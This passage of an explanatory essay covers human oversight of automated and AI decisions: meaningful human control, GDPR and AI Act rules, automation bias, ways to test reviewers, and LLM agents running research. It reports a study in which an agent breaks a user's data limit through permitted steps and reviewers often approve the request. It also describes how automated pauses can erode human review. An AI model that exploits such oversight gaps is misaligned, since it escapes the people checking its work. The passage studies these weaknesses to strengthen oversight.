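| The system's actions link to the decisions of people who know they are responsible | For each refused applicant, the lender can find out who chose the data, the objective and the model |

The third property includes a rule about proportions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems:

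ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A manager who has the final word on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations has the authority to decide but too little ability to control the decision. Ability includes time and tools as well as skill. An employer who received the software's scores only after the selection had finished would have no control.

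Under the fourth property, people who make a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it. If something later goes wrong, others should be able to find the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log all morally important decisions, and concede that this may go further than the original tracing condition. Such a log would also cover more than an ordinary AutoML log, which lists the settings and score of every trial but usually not who chose accuracy as the objective.

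Critics have complained that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context in which people use a system, and gives designers no concrete guidance. The complaint about context has the best reply, which is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the reasons a system must respond to, and how responsive it must be, to vary with the setting. For example, they would require more responsiveness from a care robot facing a distressed patient than from a robot in a shop.

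The four properties only partly answer the other two complaints. They give a team something to discuss and improve, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the properties don't translate directly into design guidelines or measurements. They consider each property necessary, so a system that completely lacks one isn't under meaningful human control, but having all four may not be sufficient. Deciding how much of each is enough requires a detailed study of the case. An auditor could use the properties to show that a lender lacks meaningful control over its model, but would find it much harder to certify that the lender has such control.

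### When the law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

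Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations may be tempted to add a person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited one way of doing this, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

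The judgment's reasoning is close to a test of whether human input changed the outcome. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the bank employee who sends the letter isn't making the decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a related test. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also allows such decisions more widely than before, with safeguards such as the right to human intervention. A nominal reviewer does not count as meaningful involvement, but the Act leaves regulators and courts to work out how much involvement is enough.

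All three rules concern decisions about individuals. They can lead a lender to have a competent person review each refusal, but that reviewer judges the output of a model that someone else or an automated search has already chosen.

### Twelve assumptions about the person in charge

A rule that requires human involvement will do little if the human can't do the job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined this problem in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic. The document does not interpret the law.

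| Assumption | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| The system will work only in the conditions it was designed for | Real conditions vary, as when road markings are missing |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to pass them on |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | People tend to trust a recommendation, especially on technical matters |
| A supervised decision isn't automated | It is, in effect, if the supervisor accepts the output because a computer produced it |
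| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of overriding the system and being wrong |
| People and machines work better together | The result can combine human slowness with the machine's inflexibility |
| Operators have the means to override the system | The screen may give them too little information, or the controls may be poor |
| Explanations improve oversight | They can make a flawed output more convincing |
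| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Subtle errors go unnoticed, and developers may test less |
| Operators know what to do | Many organisations never say when they should step in |
| Operators are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of watching |
| Operators have suitable intentions | Their employer may reward speed or profit |

Several of these failures occurred together in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but many could hardly do so because they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

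In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated demands that welfare recipients repay money. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system, but many processed the demands without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Better explanations or more override controls would not have solved this problem, since staff already had what they needed to intervene.

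The British exam algorithm of 2020 is the case closest to the choice of a model. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator's external advisory group was involved before the results came out, when a change could have helped every student, but it lacked control because it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Operators need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. Employers would carry out most of the measures it proposes. It says organisations should give operators enough time, decent working conditions, and training that includes examples of the system failing. It also says they should not use operators as scapegoats,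 which is consistent with the principle that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority.

Its technical advice is to prefer models that people can read, such as decision trees, when the stakes are high. It also recommends explanations for models that are too complex to read, although it lists faith in explanations among the twelve mistakes. These positions are compatible because an explanation can help a critical reviewer but mislead a trusting one. An organisation would have to find out whether its reviewers are critical or trusting.

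The EDPS discusses several ways to do that or to catch what a single reviewer misses:

- Outside auditors can check how often operators depart from the system's advice. In Spain, an audit found that police followed a tool for assessing domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect justified trust, so the figure raises a question without answering it.
- Operators can record their own judgement before they see the system's.
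- Two people can review the same decision. If they work independently, the first can't influence the second.
- When there are too many decisions to review, operators can check a sample. But by then the decisions may already have done harm, and errors outside the sample stay hidden.
- Supervisors can plant test cases. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells the screeners whether they caught them.

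The planted cases would suit model approval well. A lender could slip a deliberately faulty model into the queue and see who sends it back. That would distinguish between the two credit officers from the first section, who had identical approval rates.

Another proposal, "institutionalised distrust", assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using the system at all, rotate the people who supervise it, make decisions collectively, publish tests of how well the oversight works and let people challenge the results in court. Because the justification comes before the system is used, it is one of the few measures that could affect the choice of model. The EDPS deliberately concentrates mostly on oversight while a system is running, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect.

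### Oversight of a system in use

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) goes beyond data protection law by regulating AI systems themselves. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include tools for hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it, so a lender that builds and uses its own credit model has both sets of duties.

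Article 14, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

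This idea of control is much more detailed than putting a person at the end of a process. It covers most of what Article 36 demanded in 2013, and the duties on deployers resemble the rule about ability and authority. But a system can comply by making intervention possible. The overseer and the employer determine whether the overseer's reasons ever affect the outcome.

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to credit and hiring tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

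One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then. That standard covers quality management, so providers still have no official standard for how to carry out effective oversight.

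The amending law also softened a duty that matters for tracing. All providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A separate competence requirement applies to people who oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't necessarily cover the data scientists and managers who choose a model before anyone oversees it.

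### Who answers for the search?

The search that produces a credit model is over before the model is in use. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to supervise that search, though it may influence it indirectly, since a provider that expects overseers to understand the model has a reason to exclude very complicated ones. Other parts of the AI Act apply to development, but they cover some of the eight points from the first section more fully than others.

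| Point | What the provider of a high-risk system has to do |
|---|---|
| Data and labels | Manage the quality of the data and examine them for bias |
| Features | Document how it prepared the data |
| Objective | Document what the system is designed to optimise |
| Search space | Explain the key design choices, which may include this one |
| Budget | Document the computing resources used |
| Next candidate | Nothing specific |
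| Final model | Test it against measures defined in advance |
| Deployment | Make human oversight possible and supply instructions |

These duties are useful. A provider that has to write down what its system optimises may notice that it has treated a missed default and a wrongly refused borrower as equally bad. Testing against measures defined in advance makes it harder to pick whichever score looks best afterwards.

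But they are mainly duties to manage, test and document. A provider could let software choose the features, the model and every setting, describe this accurately in the file, and comply. No provision specifically requires it to report how many candidate models the search tried, or to tell a rejected applicant that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

The amending law simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. This saves them money, but if the simplified form leaves out the reasons for a design choice, it will be harder to trace the choice to a person.

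The documentation must include test reports signed by the people responsible for them. These signatures show who tested the final model, but not necessarily who chose the objective that the search optimized. That person may have influenced the applicants' chances more than anyone who signed.

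## When people approve a machine's choice without checking it

The AI Act will require lenders to have a competent person who can overrule a high-risk system. This protects applicants only if that person notices when the system is wrong. People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an AutoML tool might report no problems with a credit model's data, and the reviewer might then overlook a feature whose value isn't known when someone applies. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the reviewer might approve the model the tool recommends even though the figures on the screen show that it misses most large defaults.

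In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the earlier experiments and found that complacency, a closely related failure to monitor a system, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A data scientist who approves models between other projects works under these conditions.

The effort needed to reject a machine's answer also affects whether people accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check carbon emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. A lender creates the same imbalance if approving a model takes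 one click and rejecting it takes a written justification. In the study, people who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey also caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

The bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing their own kind of work. The results with experts are encouraging, but a credit officer who reviews an AutoML result is an expert in lending and may know little about choosing models.

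### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

As the example of the two credit officers showed, an approval rate can't reveal rubber-stamping. Suppose a lender has 200 models up for approval and 20 of them are flawed. One reviewer rejects ten at random, another rejects ten that are all flawed, and a third rejects half the models at random. The first two both approve 95% of the models, but the first catches only one flawed model on average, while the second catches ten. The third approves 50% and also catches ten on average, despite choosing at random.

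| Reviewer | Flawed models caught | Sound models rejected | Approval rate | Flawed share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 at random | About 1 | About 9 | 95% | 10% |
| Rejects 10 flawed models | 10 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Rejects 100 at random | About 10 | About 90 | 50% | 10% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches ten flawed models and the other catches one. Counting only the flawed models caught would also be misleading, because the reviewer who rejects half of all models catches ten as well.

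Signal detection theory offers a better measure. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains, it separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell flawed work from sound work, from the amount of evidence they want before they reject anything. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of flawed models rejected) − z(share of sound models rejected)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Both random reviewers have a sensitivity of 0 because they reject flawed and sound models at the same rate. A reviewer who rejected half of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones would have a sensitivity of about 1.6.

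The lender can't calculate this from its approval log, because the log doesn't record which models were flawed. An approval rate is informative only when it is 100%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%.

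Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. But the agents' developers released updates during the study, and better code would also receive more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they couldn't rule out that reviewers approved more of it because it had improved.

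### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to studying how a person reviews an AutoML result. The researchers gave data scientists a finished model with planted faults, which they had chosen after interviewing six data scientists about common problems at work. The model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one fault, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

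Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two tools to examine the data and the model. One, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read the model directly.

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four of the 11 questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under several names. The scoring was generous, since the researchers asked about each problem and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding it. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

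Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on some charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment, although at most 5.6% could accurately explain the scores on any type of chart.

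The false charts lowered people's confidence but did not clearly change their decisions. Such doubts make little difference for a lender, because the same model still goes into use.

Participants with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to do better, giving lower deployment ratings. One participant saw that marital status was the strongest predictor of income and asked whether a lender should then approve married people and refuse single ones. People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports the EDPS's preference for readable models.

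Kaur's participants may have been less careful than they would be at work, because their answers didn't put a real model into use. But someone reviewing an AutoML result faces a difficulty that those participants didn't, because the winning model's score is probably inflated.

### When a person makes the result worse

A reviewer who does step in may not improve the outcome. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

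On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss, because picking the better of two measured results favours the one that was lucky. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

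Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study, which used the same type of interface for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The findings suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

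The performance of human-AI combinations fell on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and rose on creative tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), though the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Approving a model is a decision between fixed options, and in nearly all of the experiments a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input, as a model reviewer does.

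Lenders still have reason to keep the reviewer, even though a credit officer who overrides a search's ranking on a hunch about which model will predict best will probably lose accuracy. The officer may also have to judge whether the model should use the default rate of an applicant's college, and comparing scores can't settle that question. The meta-analysis doesn't apply to this judgement because it covers only tasks that both people and AI could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division in advance, and their results were positive but very uncertain.

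Combining people and AI can also work well when each contributes something different. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written medical cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors that cancelled out. A reviewer who adopts the system's answer adds no independent judgment that could offset the system's errors.

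### Approving an agent's work

AI agents that use software tools often ask a person for permission before they act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of the 105 partly to users who had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained a command but didn't explain what it would do to the files.

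*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better requests lead to better decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

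Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The last column below applies the sensitivity formula to the combined results for each interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
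| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

People with more information rejected more requests, both safe and unsafe, but they also got better at telling the two apart. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

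In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's work passes the tests but is still wrong. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write short programs, some of which had defects that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. An AutoML reviewer is in a similar position when a flawed model has a good validation score.

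Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They usually didn't suspect the ones they missed, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

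Time spent was a better sign of careful work than confidence. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so keystroke counts would be a poor measure of how carefully they checked.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the gain. Obvious failures seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

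More detailed displays don't reliably solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors while reading lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, which suggest that people make spot checks instead of reviewing everything.

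### Who takes the blame?

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that such policies can do harm. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. As a result, they also make faulty systems look acceptable, because officials can point to a reviewer instead of fixing the system or deciding not to use it.

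The reviewer may then take the blame for the system's mistakes. Green discusses a case in Detroit where police wrongly arrested a man after face recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives may well have deserved criticism, but blaming them diverts attention from the decision to use the software. Similarly, the supplier of a faulty AutoML tool for lending could point out that the bank's own reviewer approved the model.

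Like the "institutionalised distrust" described earlier, Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to submit its justification for public review, along with evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Others think review fails mostly because organisations set it up badly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists conditions for effective review. Some match the EDPS's advice, such as giving reviewers enough time and having them record their own judgement first. Reviewers should also be able to do the task unaided, encounter enough errors to stay alert, and work outside the team that builds or runs the system. But many reviewers lack time. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green himself says overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

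The experiments give this view some support. Advanced programmers caught more defects than beginners, people caught more after feedback, and reviewers with better information approved fewer unsafe requests. But the advanced programmers still missed more than four in ten hidden defects, so good conditions reduce errors without making a reviewer reliable as the final check.

Green's claim about people's abilities therefore looks too sweeping, since the quality of review depends heavily on who reviews what and under which conditions. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. If quality varies this much, a lender has to test its own reviewers rather than assume they are effective. Reviewers could also use the results to protect themselves, by showing that the lender had assigned them a check it knew they couldn't perform.

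### How to test a reviewer

The most direct way to test whether people check a machine's choice before approving it is to plant flawed models among the real ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting known errors when natural ones are too rare to measure. It compares the practice to the simulated emergencies that reactor operators face when they renew their qualifications.

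A lender would need to plant only a few flawed models to test whether a reviewer is checking them. A reviewer who rejects 5% of models at random has about a 2% chance of catching two or more of five planted models, while one who catches half of all flawed models has an 81% chance. The lender should also record how many sound models each reviewer rejects, because otherwise a reviewer could score best by rejecting everything.

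The planted faults have to be realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers looked for 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI systems found them easily, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A lender could likewise remove from a model's report the number of candidates the search had tried, and see who asks for it. A second planted model could rely on the borrower's last payment, and a third could have an excellent overall score but miss most large defaults.

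Such a test only measures whether people catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and it doesn't show whether the person or their software found the fault. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* therefore recommends testing the same people with and without their automated checker and comparing their squared sensitivity (d′²). Suppose reviewers with the checker reject 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′² of about 6.6. Without it, they reject 60% and 20%, and d′² falls to 1.2. Most of the apparent skill came from the checker, so the lender would be poorly protected against any kind of fault the checker misses.

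A different test has reviewers write down their choice and reasons before they see which model the search recommends. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first also reduces over-reliance, so the procedure can improve the review as well as measure it. For a credit model, the reviewer could receive several candidates in random order, with their errors and features but not their ranks. If reviewers often choose differently at first and then nearly always switch to the recommended model, the lender should ask what changed their minds. A good reason would be something about the model that they had overlooked.

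The lender could also vary the recommendation. Two groups of reviewers would examine the same candidate models, with a different one marked as the winner for each group. If both groups mostly approve whichever model is marked, the mark is determining the choice. As with the planted faults, somebody has to make sure that no model from the test is used on real applicants.

Finally, the lender should check whether the team resubmits a rejected planted model unchanged and a second reviewer approves it, since that would undo the first reviewer's refusal.

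## 2025–2026: Language-model agents run the experiments

A language-model agent doesn't need a list of hyperparameters written in advance, whereas Auto-WEKA searched a space of 786 that people had listed. That space was too large to explore fully, but anyone could read the list and remove an entry.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that proposed its own hypotheses and tested each by changing the model's code or settings.

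This freedom makes deleting a column a weaker control. In an ordinary AutoML search, a lender can exclude the college default rate by deleting its column. But an agent that still has the name of each applicant's college could write code that groups colleges by how often their former students defaulted, which would rebuild much of the same variable. The lender would also have to forbid the agent from reconstructing the variable, and somebody would have to read the code to check that it had complied.

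### Changing a training run while it proceeds

People usually choose a model's training settings, start the run and watch. If something goes wrong, they stop the run, change a setting and start again. *Interactive Training*, from October 2025, presents software that lets a person or an agent change a run without stopping it.

The run sends its measurements to a control server, which passes them to a dashboard. When a user sends a command, such as a change to the learning rate (how far each step changes the model), the server queues it and the training program carries it out after its current step. Users can also update the training data or start a new branch of training from a saved copy of the model. The software keeps the old branch for comparison.

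In the first of three demonstrations, an expert adjusted the learning rate of a small language model by hand and reached a lower validation loss than a fixed schedule did. In the second, the language model o4-mini replaced the expert. The run began with a learning rate of 0.005, which was far too high and 500 times the starting value in the first demonstration. At each step, the agent read a summary of the logs and chose to double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. Nine halvings are enough to reduce the rate by a factor of 500, and the agent rescued the run.

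Neither result shows that live adjustment beats a good automated search, because the expert was compared with one fixed schedule and the agent with a deliberately wrong setting.

In the third demonstration, people influenced a model through their behaviour without supervising anything. The model imitated a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen. While training continued, the developers fed it 746 recordings of visitors using the online version over 14 days. It got visibly better at what visitors often did, such as opening a web browser. The developers still decided which recordings to use.

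Live changes make a run harder to reproduce, since another expert would have made different ones. The software therefore logs every command so someone can replay them. A replay shows that a person cut the learning rate at a certain step, but the command doesn't include the reason.

### Ten weeks and nine interventions

Safdar and Saadeldin gave a single agent the harder job of designing an unusual kind of image classifier over about ten weeks and 100 experiments. The agent ran one experiment at a time, keeping each change that improved accuracy and undoing the others. The researchers recorded every human intervention, nine in all, including the original brief and the decision to stop.

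Accuracy on the first dataset rose by 26.9 percentage points, about four fifths of which came from the agent's first successful idea. Progress then slowed, and six of the last 29 experiments in the first phase improved accuracy, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept adjusting settings without detecting that it had exhausted the gains available from them.

The researchers stepped in and gave the agent access to published research and permission to change the code. The share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. Because the researchers gave it both at once, nobody can tell which one mattered. It is also unclear whether the agent would eventually have recovered alone.

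In the last phase, the agent sometimes diagnosed its own problem, writing that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule that decides which changes to keep. People wrote this rule, and the agent followed it faithfully. It makes the search greedy in the same way as the algorithms that grow decision trees, so a bold redesign that needs three experiments to show a benefit is discarded after the first.

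People had more influence over the supposedly open search than the number of interventions suggests. Before the last phase, the researchers added five example directions to the brief, and the agent then tried adaptations of all five. The examples largely determined what the agent explored, although they improved accuracy only slightly. Two of 18 experiments helped, by a combined 0.26 points.

### Seven levels of human involvement

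Safdar and Saadeldin had only one run, so they couldn't compare different amounts of supervision. *AutoResearchClaw*, from May 2026, made that comparison. Its system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from reading the literature to finishing a paper, and the experiment ran it on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10, and no journal or conference was involved.

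| Mode | Stages with human input | Valid papers, of 10 | Accepted papers | Accepted share of valid papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 4.03 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 5.08 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 7.27 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 3 | 42.9% | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5.19 |

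CoPilot's six stages were choosing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, analyzing the results, writing the draft and doing a final quality check. Pre-Experiment had only the first three stages and Post-Experiment only the last three, and both did much worse than CoPilot. Early input could shrink an experiment to fit the computing budget, but it didn't prevent overclaiming in the paper later. Late input could correct the claims, though not supply evidence the experiment hadn't produced. In the tree-drawing comparison of 2000, by contrast, people seemed to help most at the start.

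Good input helped on one topic, a comparison of cross-validation methods. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods produced an error of exactly zero. An automatic check warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued, and the paper passed the test for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the input included an instruction to check that the methods produced different results. This time they did, so the paper could compare them.

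### A script in place of a person

The samples are small. CoPilot succeeded on seven of eight topics and Step-by-Step on five of ten, but a gap at least this large in CoPilot's favor would occur about 12% of the time even if the two modes were equally good. If topics that never produced a valid paper count as failures, CoPilot succeeded on seven of ten and Step-by-Step still on five. The average scores differ more clearly, by 2.16 points on the topics that both modes completed. But each mode ran only once per topic, and *AutoResearchClaw* warns that a single unlucky turn can decide how a run ends.

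The scores for the cross-validation topic came from the system's own quality check at stage 20, where CoPilot, Step-by-Step and Gate-Only also received human input. Having input there may have helped all three against Full-Auto, but it can't explain CoPilot's lead over the other two. A separate test without human input casts more doubt on what the scores measure. Removing the software that compares a paper's numbers with the experiment's records raised the number of accepted papers from three in ten to five in ten, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

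No people took part in the experiment; the "human" input was a prewritten script that delivered expert advice at set stages. Because a script doesn't get bored or rush approvals, the experiment can't show whether frequent approvals wear people out. It also can't show what an alert expert would have noticed at the 17 stages outside CoPilot's six.

The script also makes the main result harder to explain. Every mode received the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered all 23, so it should have had CoPilot's advice plus 17 more inputs, mostly plain approvals. *AutoResearchClaw* suggests that these approvals added noise. But an approval without a comment gives the system very little to act on, so it is hard to see how a series of them could lower the score by two points out of ten. Chance may explain part of the difference. CoPilot could also pause for input at moments of high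 uncertainty, an advantage unrelated to leaving the other stages alone.

Those extra pauses may explain why the paper's intervention counts differ. The results table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text lists 19 and 29. CoPilot needed about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step according to the table, but about two thirds as many according to the text. CoPilot may have had 19 interventions, so the experiment doesn't prove that a few are enough.

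A comparison of only the experiments, not the finished papers, found a smaller benefit across 25 topics, with CoPilot scoring 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. Well-placed advice probably helps, but the rise from 25% to 87.5% is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Asking less often

The extra pauses come from a function called SmartPause, which estimates how uncertain the system is at each stage and stops for a person when the uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the person's past decisions, so the system pauses more at stages where they often overruled it and continues without them at stages where they nearly always approved.

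This is a sensible way to save an expert's time if approval means the work was good. Suppose two laboratories each produce 100 plans at some stage. In the first, two plans are flawed and the reviewer rejects both. In the second, 20 are flawed and a tired reviewer rejects only two of them. Both reviewers approve 98% of the plans, so their approval rates give SmartPause the same grounds for ending review. The first laboratory would lose little. In the second, the reviewer's failure to check would lead the software to remove the review, and 20 flawed plans in every hundred would go through instead of 18.

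The mistake is also hard to undo, because with fewer pauses the reviewer has fewer chances to overrule anything, so the record that justified the change stays as it is. Relying on the system's uncertainty also misses confident mistakes, a weakness familiar from active learning.

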